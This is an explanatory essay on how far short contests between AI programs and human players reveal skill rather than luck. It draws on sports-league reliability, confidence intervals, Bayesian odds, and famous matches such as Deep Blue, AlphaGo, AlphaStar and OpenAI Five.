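# Luck and skill when an AI beats people in a small contest

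## What a contest result measures

Computer scientists have tested their programs against people in contests since the early days of chess programming. A program plays a champion at a board game, competes with human forecasters in a tournament, or attempts the problems in a programming olympiad, and the organisers compare the scores. The method is attractive because the rules are public and the human opponents want to win. But most of these contests are short, and, as in any sport, the better side does not always win a short contest.

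When an AI beats people once, or beats them narrowly, what we can conclude about who is better depends mostly on how much chance affects each game and how many games they play.

### Skill and luck

Skill here means the result a player would average over endless repeats of the contest under the same conditions. Luck is the actual result minus that average. If a poker player would average $2 an hour at a certain table but wins $50 in one hour, $2 of that result is skill and $48 is luck. Luck can be negative, and it averages out to zero over the repeats. An article on gambling law in the magazine *Chance* says that in roulette and craps, a gambler's winning percentage settles at its average with repeated play, and luck disappears. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies the idea to tests of AI models. It treats the score on each question as a mean plus a random part that averages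 zero. It also treats the questions as a sample from a much larger pool, because the aim is to measure the underlying skill and not the score on one particular set.

Nobody can repeat a contest endlessly under the same conditions, because people learn and tire, and companies replace their models. Those conditions include the opponent, the time limit, the permitted tools and any handicap, and changing any of them changes the long-run average. The opponent matters more than one might expect, because in some games player A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A (Gilbert and Wells, 2018, *Ludometrics*).

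*Luck vs. skill in poker* (2014), a post on a statistics blog, lists several other candidate definitions of luck and skill, including ones based on the spread of results between players and on how much players can improve. It also notes that rigorous definitions are surprisingly rare in writing on game theory. In *Distinguishing luck from skill through statistical simulation*, Guo, Khuu and colleagues track a player's equity (roughly, what the player's position is worth) through single hands of Texas Hold'em poker. They count changes in equity from dealing cards as luck and changes from betting decisions as skill. This method is appealing for poker, but it requires a way to value every position, which few contests offer.

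Gilbert and Wells object more generally to counting only outside forces, such as dice and cards, as luck. On that view, rock paper scissors would be as free of luck as chess, even though novices often beat experienced players at rock paper scissors and hardly ever at chess. Measuring luck against a player's long-run average avoids this problem and requires only results. Oddly, it also counts some of what players do themselves as luck. If a grandmaster overlooks a simple checkmate once in a thousand games, that lapse counts as bad luck. Gilbert and Wells accept this and defend it with a borrowed example, a game in which one player picks an eight-digit number and the other has ten seconds to name the digit of pi at that position. A person can only guess, even though the game has no dice or hidden cards.

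### Where luck enters

Luck in card games comes visibly from the deal, while in prediction contests it comes from the events themselves. A forecaster who correctly gives the home team a 70% chance of winning will still look wrong three times in ten, and in those cases a rival who said 50% will score better.

Pairings are a less obvious source of luck. Gilbert and Wells imagine a crowd of rock paper scissors players who all commit to their moves before the organisers draw the opponents. No player behaves randomly, but each result depends entirely on the draw. The problem set in an olympiad has a similar effect, because an entrant who is strong on one kind of problem gains when the jury happens to set two of them. A person's form also varies from day to day, and a chess player may find an unusually clever move in one game and miss an ordinary one in the next.

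A language model adds randomness of its own because it draws each next piece of text from a set of probabilities, so it can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this with coding agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task. Each agent attempted the same 500 programming tasks in ten separate runs. Depending on the agent and its settings, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run. With five attempts per task, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% all five times. The agents used open models from 2025, and the strongest model also varied the least, so the effect may be smaller in today's best systems.

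Setting a model's temperature to zero does not necessarily remove this randomness. Temperature controls how freely a model departs from its most likely next word, and at zero the model should always choose that word. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores still varied at zero, with one agent's ranging from 19.8% to 25.2%. Rounding and the way servers process requests in batches slightly change the model's numbers, so runs diverge early and the small differences grow into different solutions. Some recent models do not accept a temperature setting. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), a study of software that removes personal details from medical records, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 rejected the setting.

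Luck affects a model's score even if the model always gives the same answer to the same question. Miller works through a true/false test on which the model's chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. The variance that comes from the choice of questions then triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single run before the temperature was lowered. All the luck now comes from which questions are chosen, much as it came from the draw in the rock paper scissors crowd. It is also harder to remove, because asking the same questions again no longer helps.

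### Five games between equals

Suppose a program and a club champion play five games, with no draws, and no game affects the next. The program's win probability is its chance of winning a single game, and 50% means the two are equally skilled. In that case, all 32 possible sequences of winners are equally probable, so the chance of each score is the number of sequences that produce it divided by 32. The table compares these chances with those for a program with a 70% win probability.

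| Program's score | Equal players | Program wins 70% of games |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 3.1% | 16.8% |
| 4–1 | 15.6% | 36.0% |
| 3–2 | 31.3% | 30.9% |
| 2–3 | 31.3% | 13.2% |
| 1–4 | 15.6% | 2.8% |
| 0–5 | 3.1% | 0.2% |

Six of the 32 sequences give the program at least four wins, so a program equal to the champion wins 4–1 or better in 18.75% of such matches. The chance that either side does so is 37.5%. The 18.75% figure applies if the observer chose in advance to watch for a win by the program, and 37.5% applies if a 4–1 win for the champion would have impressed the observer just as much.

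The standard error is the typical distance between a measured average and the true one. For the share of games won, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the win probability and n is the number of games. If two equal players play five games, the measured share is typically about 22 percentage points away from the true 50%. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of games, so it falls to about 11 points with 20 games and about 2 points with 500.

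A confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a method that covers the true value in a stated share of cases, usually 95%. The standard formula, which Miller recommends for tests with many questions, takes the measured average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, using the measured share in place of p. It gives bad intervals for short matches. For a 4–1 win, the interval runs from 45% to 115%. For a 5–0 sweep, the standard error is zero and the interval is a single point at 100%, which would mean the program could never lose. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that the formula's intervals covered the true value too rarely. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals covered it only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either Bayesian intervals or a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927. Wilson's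 interval for the 4–1 win runs from 38% to 96%, so the result is consistent both with a program clearly weaker than the champion and with one that hardly ever loses.

The 95% is how often the method produces an interval containing the true value over many uses. Any single interval either contains the true value or does not, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. People who know statistics get this wrong too. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to professional statisticians, and found misreadings of this sort in every group.

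Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size if it exists. Suppose the organisers will call the program better only if its score is one that an equal program would reach less than 5% of the time. Only 5–0 qualifies. A program that wins 70% of its games sweeps 16.8% of matches, so the power is about 17%, and the organisers would miss this large difference about five times in six. If they also want to be able to declare the champion better, with the same 5% limit on false alarms overall, no score qualifies, because equal players produce a sweep in one direction or the other 6.25% of the time. A match with such low power can easily end without a statistically significant winner, and Greenland and colleagues list treating "no significant difference" as "no difference" among the standard mistakes.

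### Three claims that sound alike

After an AI wins a contest against people, observers tend to make one of three claims: that it won this event, that it is at least as good as the people it competed against, or that it is better than the best people. These claims need very different amounts of evidence.

The claim "It won this event" is only about the result, so it requires honest scoring and equal rules but no statistics. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that a specialised AI system scored 535.4 out of 600 on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for secondary-school pupils. The top human scored 498.27, and the system worked under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. The paper's claim to be the first is also only about the result,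 that the system outscored the best contestant on one olympiad's problem set.

The claim "It is at least as good as these people" is about long-run average performance, across all the problem sets the jury might have written and the contestants' good and bad days. Testing it requires someone to decide beforehand how much worse still counts as "as good", and then to compare that threshold with the low end of the confidence interval. If the threshold is a 45% win probability, the 4–1 match above does not establish the claim, because its interval extends down to 38%.

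The claim that an AI is better than the best people also covers people who never entered the contest. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the chess computer Deep Blue, which defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an early example of superhuman performance. Kasparov was the right opponent for such a claim, but the match lasted only six games. The report also quotes the highest Elo rating a human has reached, Magnus Carlsen's 2882 in 2014. The difference between two players' Elo ratings gives the expected score when they play each other. Because ratings are based on many games, they can support such a claim far better than one match can.

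People often blur these claims by not specifying which humans they mean. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) asks "compared to which humans?" and distinguishes a system at the level of the median person from one that outperforms large groups of experts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) is more critical. It argues that definitions of general AI as matching or exceeding human performance leave "human" unspecified and owe their apparent success to an unstated choice of a favourable comparison group.

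### When the AI loses

A single loss, like a single win, is weak evidence of a program's skill. If someone is undecided about whether a program wins 60% or 40% of its games, a win is one and a half times as probable at the higher rate, and a loss is one and a half times as probable at the lower rate, so either result should shift their opinion equally far, in opposite directions. A single game can refute only an absolute claim, such as "it never loses" or "no program can beat her".

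The Korean daily Segye Ilbo over-read results in both directions within a week in July 2026, when the Go program KataGo played three games against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. After KataGo won the first, the newspaper ran 이 (2026), *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*, with a headline about the wall of AI that even Shin could not cross. After Shin won the next two, it ran 권 (2026), *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, which found hope for "human intelligence" in his comeback. But each side has an even chance of winning a three-game match between equals. Shin and KataGo also did not play on level terms. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), Shin had a head start of two stones, and in the deciding game he had five hours to think while KataGo had to answer every move within 20 seconds.

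## How much of a result is luck

We can separate skill from luck in the results of a whole league, but not in the score of a single match. Luck alone would spread the teams' records by a predictable amount, so if the records are more spread out than that, the teams must differ in skill.

### Splitting the spread of results

Statisticians measure spread by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, or the square of the standard deviation. If luck is independent of skill, the two variances add up:

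observed variance = skill variance + luck variance

The luck variance of a winning percentage over n games is p(1 − p)/n, the square of the standard error used for the five-game match. For a team that wins half its games, this is 0.25/n. That figure is a good approximation for nearly every team in a professional league, since even a team that wins 60% of its games has a luck variance of 0.24/n.

*Quantifying luck vs. skill in sports*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, reproduces a worked example for Major League Baseball by the analysts Tom Tango and Phil Birnbaum. Among teams that played at least 160 games in a season, up to 2009, winning percentages had a standard deviation of 0.070, or about 11 wins a season. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of √(0.25/162) = 0.039, or about 6 wins. Subtracting the variance due to luck from the total variance leaves about 0.0034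 for skill, which is a standard deviation of 0.058.

Over a full season, then, skill accounts for about 69% of the variance in records. This share is the reliability. It is much lower over fewer games, because luck variance grows as n shrinks while skill variance stays the same. The two are equal when 0.25/n = 0.058², which happens at about 74 games. For any number of games,

reliability = n/(n + 74)

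That gives about 1% after one game and 6% after five. To reach 90%, a baseball team would have to play 666 games, which is more than four seasons, without getting better or worse.

The calculation treats every game as a coin toss weighted by the team's skill. One commenter on the post objected that "luck" then means whatever the model leaves out, including injuries and the choice of pitcher. *Batting Average as the Product of Two Rates* (2026) has a similar problem. It splits a hitter's batting average into one rate that behaves like a skill and another that behaves mostly like noise, but the noisy rate still partly reflects how hard and at what angle the hitter strikes the ball.

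### Shrinking a record toward the mean

Reliability is also the fraction of a team's distance from the league average that we should expect to last. The best estimate of the team's skill is the league average plus reliability times that distance. A shortcut in baseball is to add 37 imaginary wins and 37 imaginary losses to the team's record. A team that finishes 100–62 becomes 137–99, so its estimated skill is 58.1%, or 94 wins a season. A team that starts 2–6 becomes 39–43, or 47.6%. A 4–1 start raises the estimate from 50% to only 51.9%.

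The number of imaginary games is always 74, however long the record. This surprised Birnbaum, who had expected short records to need fewer until he worked through the algebra. A commenter on the post gave an intuitive reason. A team's own record and the league average are both estimates of its skill, and each should count in inverse proportion to its error variance. After n games, the record's error variance is 0.25/n and the league average's is 0.058², so the weights are in the ratio n to 74. Insurers use the same formula to decide how much a customer's own claims should affect the premium.

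The number of games needed for skill and luck to weigh equally differs greatly between sports. *How much of an NBA team's won-loss record is from skill*, a later post on Gelman's blog, looks at professional basketball teams about 30 games into the 2023–24 season. Their winning percentages had a standard deviation of 0.18, while luck alone would have produced 0.09. The total variance was therefore four times the luck variance, and the skill variance was three times the luck variance, which makes the reliability 75%. The post concludes that skill was four times as important as luck, but that ratio uses the total variance, which includes luck. At a ratio of three, skill and luck would weigh equally after about 10 games. The usual number may be somewhat higher, because these data cover only one season, in which Detroit set a record for consecutive losses.

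Shrinking toward the league average is right only if we know nothing else about the team. The basketball post also compares bookmakers' forecasts from before the season with their forecasts after 30 games. The bookmakers gave about two-thirds of the weight to their earlier forecast and one-third to the new results. In effect, they treated what they already knew about a team as worth 56 games.

### Measurements in sports leagues

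Aoki, Assunção and Vaz de Melo (2017), in *Luck is Hard to Beat*, did the same subtraction for 1,503 seasons of basketball, volleyball, handball and soccer. The data cover about 270,000 matches in 198 leagues from 84 countries between 2007 and 2016. They divided the skill variance of the final points by the observed variance to get the reliability of a full season's table. Their luck variance allows for draws and home advantage. They also simulated seasons between equal teams to see how high this ratio gets by chance.

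In every basketball season and 99.4% of volleyball seasons, the final table was more spread out than luck alone could explain. In 18% of handball seasons and 7% of soccer seasons, the table was consistent with luck alone. Aoki and colleagues attribute soccer's result to its low scores, about 2.6 goals a match, which let one lucky event decide a game.

The coefficient can be negative. In the 2014–15 Algerian soccer season it was −1.93, meaning that the variance of the teams' points was about a third of what luck alone should produce. Play stopped for a time that season after a thrown object killed a player, but it is unclear whether this explains the result.

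Another common measure of luck is how often the better team wins a single game. Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017), in *How often does the best team win?*, estimated this from betting odds on more than 55,000 games in four North American leagues. They checked that the odds matched actual results, inferred each team's strength week by week, and simulated games between random pairs of teams at a neutral venue. The better team's median chance of winning was 67% in basketball (NBA), 64% in American football (NFL), 57% in ice hockey (NHL) and 56% in baseball. Using a different method, Aoki and colleagues got a similar result for the NBA, where the weaker team won 36% of games.

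A single baseball game has a reliability of 1% even though the better team has a 56% chance of winning. That advantage is so small that the result hardly helps to identify the better team. Long seasons make up for some of this. *Randomness in Competitions* (2012) estimates the chance that the strongest team finishes with the best record at 31% in baseball, with 162 games, 30% in the NFL, with only 16, and 45% in the NBA.

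Regression to the mean can come from changes in skill as well as luck. In the model Lopez and colleagues fitted, team strength moves back toward average between seasons, by 31% in the NFL and 46% in the NHL. One likely reason is the draft, which gives weak teams the first choice of new players. A champion that does worse the next year has probably had less luck, but it may also have become a worse team.

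### Daily fantasy contests

In daily fantasy sports, people pick a team of real athletes under a salary cap and score points from what those athletes do in that day's games. US law often treats paid contests differently depending on whether skill or chance predominates. In *Luck and the Law*, Getty, Li and colleagues (2018) studied contests on the site FanDuel from the 2013/14 and 2014/15 seasons. The company supplied the data and paid for part of the work but had no editorial control.

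Getty and colleagues first checked whether choices matter at all. For each day, they generated 100 random line-ups that met the salary rules and compared them with real ones. The real line-ups won least often in hockey (68% of the time) and most often in basketball (95%).

They then compared each player's win rate in the first half of a season with their win rate in the second half. A plot of one against the other would be a round cloud centred on 50% if results were pure luck, but it stretches along the diagonal if skill lasts, because players who win early also win late. Their measure, R*, is 1 − B/A, where A is the variance along the diagonal and B is the variance across it. It is 0 for coin flipping and 1 for pure skill. People also tend to quit after a run of losses, which would make players with short histories look worse than they are, so the researchers dropped everyone's last five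 games.

R* measures nearly the same thing as the baseball calculation. B contains only the luck of half a season, which is 0.5/n, and A contains the same luck plus twice the skill variance. If everyone plays n games, 1 − B/A therefore simplifies to the skill variance divided by the sum of the skill variance and 0.25/n, which is the reliability. The number of games at which R* reaches one half corresponds to baseball's 74. Getty and colleagues put it at about 5 for fantasy basketball, 20 for baseball, 25 for football and 40 for hockey.

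The table compares these figures with those for real leagues. The rows based on odds use the spread of team strengths found by Lopez and colleagues, converted into winning percentages. The fantasy rows are rougher because they come from groups of players who had all entered at least that many contests.

| Contest | Games until skill and luck weigh equally | Reliability after 5 games |
|---|---|---|
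| MLB, from odds | about 120 | 4% |
| MLB, from records | 74 | 6% |
| NHL, from odds | about 70 | 7% |
| Fantasy hockey | about 40 | 11% |
| Fantasy football | about 25 | 17% |
| Fantasy baseball | about 20 | 20% |
| NFL, from odds | about 15 | 25% |
| NBA, from odds | about 11 | 31% |
| NBA, from records | about 10 | 33% |
| Fantasy basketball | about 5 | 50% |

The two baseball figures come from different years, which may explain part of the gap. Luck can play a far larger part in prediction contests than in anything in the table. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) examines one tournament for forecasting games and attributes only a tiny proportion of the variation in scores to skill.

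The table also shows a weakness in the legal question of whether skill "predominates". The answer depends on how many games a court decides to count, because if players differ in skill at all, reliability passes one half once they have played enough games.

*Skill vs. Chance Quantification and Relative Ranking for Popular Card & Board Games* (Banerjee, Maitra and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by scoring a game mainly on how much players improve with experience. Of its four games, chess scores highest and the card game Teen Patti lowest. Some of the data also come from a gaming company. This approach would be a poor way to judge an AI, because a program that does not learn between games shows no improvement even if it wins all of them.

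### The skill chain

Another way to measure skill in a game is to find the longest possible chain of players in which each beats the next at least 60% of the time. Gilbert and Wells take this idea from the book *Characteristics of Games* (2012). A chess chain would have 10 to 15 players, while one for the dice game Yahtzee would have only two or three. The method needs no theory of where luck comes from, but Gilbert and Wells note that a chain would be hard to build in practice, and the chess figure looks like an educated guess. On the Elo scale, an expected score of 60% corresponds to a gap of about 70 points, so a chain from a modest player rated 1300 to Magnus Carlsen at his peak of 2882 would have about 23 players.

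Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, trace the idea to the backgammon champion William Robertie, who proposed a version in 1980 in which the better player wins 70 to 75% of the time at each step. They note that such a chain gets longer as more people join, because a larger group contains more extreme players. Their own measure, depth of competition, counts the steps between a typical pair of players, where one step means that the better player wins 73% of the time. They fitted it to thousands of results in each of several games and found a depth of 0.68 for tournament Scrabble, 1.17 for online chess and 1.44 for professional tennis.

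Jerdee and Newman also report the distance between the best and worst players in each dataset. If each player beats the next 60% of the time, that distance is a chain of roughly 6 players for Scrabble, 10 for chess and 14 for tennis. The chess data come from a sample of regular players on one website, and their chain is less than half as long as the one that ends with Carlsen, so the comparison is weak evidence that tennis is a deeper game than chess.

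### The same game with different players

All these measures depend on the group of players as well as the game. Suppose a baseball league admitted only closely matched teams, so that the standard deviation of skill fell by half, from 0.058 to 0.029. The rules and the luck in each game would be the same, but it would take about 297 games, instead of 74, for skill and luck to matter equally. Reliability after five games would fall from 6% to under 2%.

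Luck can matter a lot among experts because their skill levels are close. Gilbert and Wells model a player's performance in each game as skill plus a random fluctuation, with the better performance winning. The fluctuation accounted for about 64% of the variance in performance among top chess players and about 59% among professional Go players. If a grandmaster played beginners, chess would look like a game of almost pure skill.

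Aoki and colleagues removed teams from leagues, starting with those that had the most extreme results, until luck could explain the rest of the table. On average they had to remove half the teams in basketball but only 19% in soccer and 14% in handball. In Spain's top soccer league, removing about three of the 20 teams was enough, and Real Madrid was among them in all ten seasons. This method probably overstates how equal the remaining teams are, because it also removes some of the luckiest and unluckiest teams, and the remaining differences are harder to detect in a smaller league.

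A single entrant can also inflate the measured differences in contests between AI models. *GENSTRAT* (2026) compares 12 language models across 50 games and subtracts the estimated noise from the variance in their results. The remaining variance between models was 0.76 with all 12 included and 0.19 without Llama 3.3 70B. The higher figure alone would greatly overstate how easily these games separate the other 11 models. Even with the noise removed, the models' relative strength varied from game to game. This variation was about a third as large as the overall differences between models, or about two-thirds without Llama.

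### An entrant from outside the field

Shrinking a record toward the mean assumes that the entrant comes from the same population as everyone else. That is reasonable for a new baseball team but may be badly wrong for an AI. Suppose a program joins a contest in which human skill is spread as it is in baseball, and wins its first 20 games. Adding 74 average games gives 57–37, an estimated win probability of 61%. The estimate is this low because a human team with a true rate of 80% would be more than five standard deviations above the mean. But we have no reason to think the spread of human skill limits what a program can do.

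A better starting point would be earlier evidence about that program or similar ones, much as the bookmakers started from their preseason forecasts. If there is none, the simplest approach is to estimate the gap from the program's games against specified opponents. If a program wins 80 of 100 games, Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 87% for its win rate. The calculation does not use the spread of skill among the humans, so it works equally well if they are evenly matched. It assumes that the games are independent, and the result applies only to opponents like the ones the program faced.

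Human results are also a poor guide to how well a much stronger entrant could do. Jerdee and Newman's model includes a second kind of luck, the fraction of games that are in effect decided by a coin toss, however unequal the players. Their best estimate for professional basketball is 0.13, but the data are also consistent with zero. Frequent upsets could mean that the game is partly random or just that the teams are close in skill, and it is hard to tell which from the records of evenly matched teams. The distinction makes little difference for those teams, but an entrant far better than any of them would lose about one game in 15 if the fraction is 0.13 and almost none if it is zero.

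## What one win or one short match proves

Shrinking a team's record toward the league average combines new results with what people already knew about the team. Bayes' rule does the same for a single match and works without a league, so it can also be used for a program unlike anything else in the field.

Suppose an observer is unsure whether a program is equal to its opponent or wins 70% of their games, and gives the two possibilities even odds, 1 to 1. The program then wins a game. That result has a probability of 0.7 under one hypothesis and 0.5 under the other, so the likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. Bayes' rule is then a multiplication:

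odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The observer's odds become 1.4 to 1, or a 58% probability that the program is better. A sceptic who started at 1 to 10 moves to 1.4 to 10, or 12%. They still disagree after seeing the same game because they based their starting odds on other knowledge.

### One win at most doubles the odds

One win can at most double the odds that a program is better than its opponent rather than equal to it, because an equal player wins half the time. If a better program would win each game with probability p, each win multiplies those odds by p/0.5, or 2p, and each loss multiplies them by 2(1 − p). Since p cannot exceed 1, n straight wins can multiply the odds by at most 2ⁿ.

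Only a program that never loses reaches this limit. It needs seven straight wins to pass 100 to 1, while a program that wins 70% of its games needs 14.

Once the program has lost a game, the ratio is largest when p equals the share of games it won. For a 4–1 score that is 1.6⁴ × 0.4, or about 2.6. This overstates the evidence for the program's skill, because it picks the most favourable hypothesis after seeing the result. A fairer method gives equal weight to every win probability from 50% to 100% and averages the ratios, which gives 1.9 for the same score.

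A match win reported without the score is even weaker evidence. If the match cannot end in a tie, equal players each win it half the time, so the report can at most double the odds that the program is better than its opponent rather than equal, however many games they played. A program that wins 60% of its games wins a best-of-five match 68% of the time, so a reported win favours a 60% win rate over equal skill by only about 1.4 to 1.

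The doubling limit applies only when the alternative is that the two sides are equally good. If the alternative is that the program is worse by the same amount, as in the earlier choice between 60% and 40%, a win multiplies the odds by p/(1 − p), which is 99 when p is 99%. A loss divides them by the same amount, so only the difference between wins and losses matters, and 4–1 is as strong evidence as 3–0.

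### One win can rule out a hopeless program

A single win is strong evidence against the idea that a program is hopeless. If a hopeless program has a 1% chance of winning each game and an equal player has a 50% chance, the equal player is 50 times as likely to win. An observer who starts with odds of 100 to 1 that the program is hopeless rather than equal would lower them to 2 to 1 after one win. After a second win, the odds would be 25 to 1 in favour of equality.

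A single win is substantial evidence against the belief that a machine is weaker only if the supposed gap is large. A win is 5 times as likely for an evenly matched machine as for one with a 10% chance of winning, but only 1.25 times as likely as for one with a 40% chance. A first victory over a champion can therefore be historic, because it undermines a widespread belief that machines are far behind, and still give almost no evidence that the machine is ahead.

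### Four famous scores

The table applies these formulas to four matches that people have cited as turning points. Both ratios compare the "better" hypothesis with the "equal" one. Draws don't affect either ratio if they are equally probable under both hypotheses.

| Match | Program's wins and losses | Largest possible ratio | Averaged ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue v Kasparov, chess, 1997 | 2–1, with three draws | 1.2 | 0.9 |
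| AlphaGo v Lee Sedol, Go, 2016 | 4–1 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| AlphaStar v two professionals, StarCraft II, 2018–19 | 10–1 | 72 | 31 |
| OpenAI Five v OG, Dota 2, 2019 | 2–0 | 4 | 2.3 |

### Deep Blue and the years of drawn matches

Garry Kasparov easily beat Deep Thought, an earlier version of IBM's Deep Blue, in two fast games in 1989 (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997, *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*). In 1996 Deep Blue won the first game of a six-game match against him but lost the match 4–2. IBM upgraded the machine, and it won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997.

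The three decisive games favour "better" over "equal" by at most 1.2 to 1. Averaged over the possible strengths of a better player, the ratio is below 1, so this score was slightly more probable from an equal player. Kasparov resigned the second game in a position that, according to later analysis, he could have drawn. If he had drawn that game and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3. He also missed a win in the fifth game.

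Kasparov and Deep Blue never played again, so the best later evidence comes from other programs. In 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz, which ran on an ordinary commercial computer. Kasparov drew 2–2 with another version of Fritz in 2003. Programs did not win decisively until 2005 and 2006, and now even chess programs on phones can beat the strongest players.

The best people and the best commercial programs therefore seem to have been about equal for several years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue used specialised hardware and may have been stronger than the programs of 2002, so we do not know whether it was better than Kasparov at the time of their match. The later matches did show that computers in general became better than people, and roughly when.

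### AlphaGo and the sixty straight wins

AlphaGo, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. Lee was one of the most successful players in the game's history. The score multiplies the odds that AlphaGo was better than Lee, rather than equal to him, by at most 2.6. An observer who put those odds at 1 to 10 before the match should have ended with at most about a 21% probability that AlphaGo was better, and one who started at 3 to 1 should have ended with at most about 89%.

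AlphaGo's four wins and one loss against Lee were overwhelming evidence that the program was not hopeless. That result is about three million times as probable for an equal player as for one with a 1% chance of winning each game. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), recalls that AlphaGo reached this milestone a decade before many experts thought possible. The match proved those experts wrong, but it left open whether AlphaGo was better than Lee or only as good.

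Between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017, a new version of AlphaGo called Master won 60 straight online games against professionals. That streak is at most 2⁶⁰, or about a billion billion, times as likely for a stronger program as for one evenly matched with its opponents. A program that wins 95% of its games would win 60 in a row less than 5% of the time, so Master's chance of winning each game was probably higher than 95%. In May 2017 it also beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3–0.

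DeepMind estimated that Master was three stones stronger than the version that played Lee, which is a large gap in Go. The streak shows that programs had overtaken people by the end of 2016, but because of that gap it is only indirect evidence about the version Lee faced in March. People have not caught up since. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that Shin needed his head start because people can no longer compete with top programs on even terms.

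The scores of the 1997 chess match and the 2016 Go match were both weak evidence, yet people and computers went on drawing chess matches for several years, while in Go the computer was winning overwhelmingly within ten months. One clue to this difference, apart from the scores, was how fast each machine had improved. Only five months before playing Lee in Seoul, AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion and a much weaker professional than Lee, 5–0. IBM's team had needed eight years to get from a heavy loss in 1989 to a narrow win in 1997.

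### AlphaStar's record of 10–1

StarCraft II is a video game in which players build an economy and command an army in real time, seeing only part of the map. In December 2018 DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat the professional Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0. After another week of training, it beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a stronger opponent, by the same score. MaNa then won an exhibition game in January 2019. *Have Hope, Humanity* (Newcomb, 2019), a news report in *Fortune*, combined these results into a single record of one win for the professionals in 11 games.

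Treated as one record, 10–1 gives a ratio of up to 72, by far the highest in the table. But DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, shows that the 11 games were not repeats of the same contest. DeepMind chose agents from a large pool, so the human players did not face one fixed opponent. Every game was on the same map, and both sides always played Protoss, one of the game's three races. TLO normally specialised in Zerg, another race.

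The biggest change in playing conditions came in the game AlphaStar lost. In its ten wins, AlphaStar could read information about every visible unit on the map at once, while people had to move a camera to see them. The agent that lost also had to use the camera, and it had trained for only seven days. A reader commenting on *TLnet*'s report, *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), suggested listing the results as 10–0 without the camera and 0–1 with it.

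That split strengthens the case for the agents without the camera and weakens it for the camera version. Ten straight wins allow a likelihood ratio of up to 1,024 for the agents without the camera, although that figure combines games against two opponents. The camera version's single loss gives no support to the claim that it was better than MaNa, since a loss is only 0.6 times as likely at a 70% win probability as at 50%.

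DeepMind argued that the camera made little difference, because the agent that used it had almost the same rating on an internal leaderboard as the one without it. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) later reported a modest effect in a simplified test. Agents trained only to imitate people beat the game's built-in "elite" opponent 96% of the time without the camera and 87% with it.

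The same paper reports a much better test of AlphaStar's skill. A new version used the camera, had a limit on how fast it could act, and played anonymously on the game's official server, which chose the maps and opponents. The final agents played 30 games with each race and won 25 as Protoss, 18 as Terran and 18 as Zerg. Their ratings put them above 99.8% of ranked players.

This result was impressive, but more modest than one would expect from the 10–1 score. The highest of the three official ratings was 6,275, while DeepMind had estimated the prototype that lost to MaNa at over 7,000, though the two scales may not match exactly. The server also picks opponents of similar rating, so winning 61 of 90 games doesn't measure AlphaStar's chances against the best professionals. In DeepMind's second announcement, *AlphaStar* (October 2019), MaNa said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

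### OpenAI Five before and after the final

Dota 2 is a video game between two teams of five, each trying to destroy the other's base. OpenAI began with a program for the one-on-one version. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2*, the program beat three well-known players 10–0, 6–0 and 2–0 on successive days in August 2017.

If the program had stayed the same, those 18 straight wins could give a ratio as high as 262,144. But OpenAI kept changing it. Sumail lost 6–0 to one day's version but beat the previous day's version 2–1. OpenAI later wrote that it had known clever strategies could beat the one-on-one program.

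Its successor for the full team game, OpenAI Five, beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0 on 13 April 2019. If the two teams were equal, OpenAI Five would win 2–0 a quarter of the time, so the ratio is at most 4. Games that drew far less attention gave stronger evidence. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists every major match. OpenAI Five won only one of its five games against professional teams in August 2018, but from October it won 12 in a row against four professional teams, including the two games against OG.

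Twelve straight wins allow a ratio of up to 4,096, but that count starts just after the last loss. All 17 games together, at 13–4, give a ratio of only about 12. A simple way to correct for the choice of starting point is to divide 4,096 by 17, the number of games at which someone could have started counting, which still leaves about 240. There is also a good reason to treat the earlier games separately, because the version that beat OG had eight times as much training as the one that lost in August and beat it 99.9% of the time (OpenAI, 2019). The 99.9% figure is somewhat too high because the older version had trained on earlier game rules.

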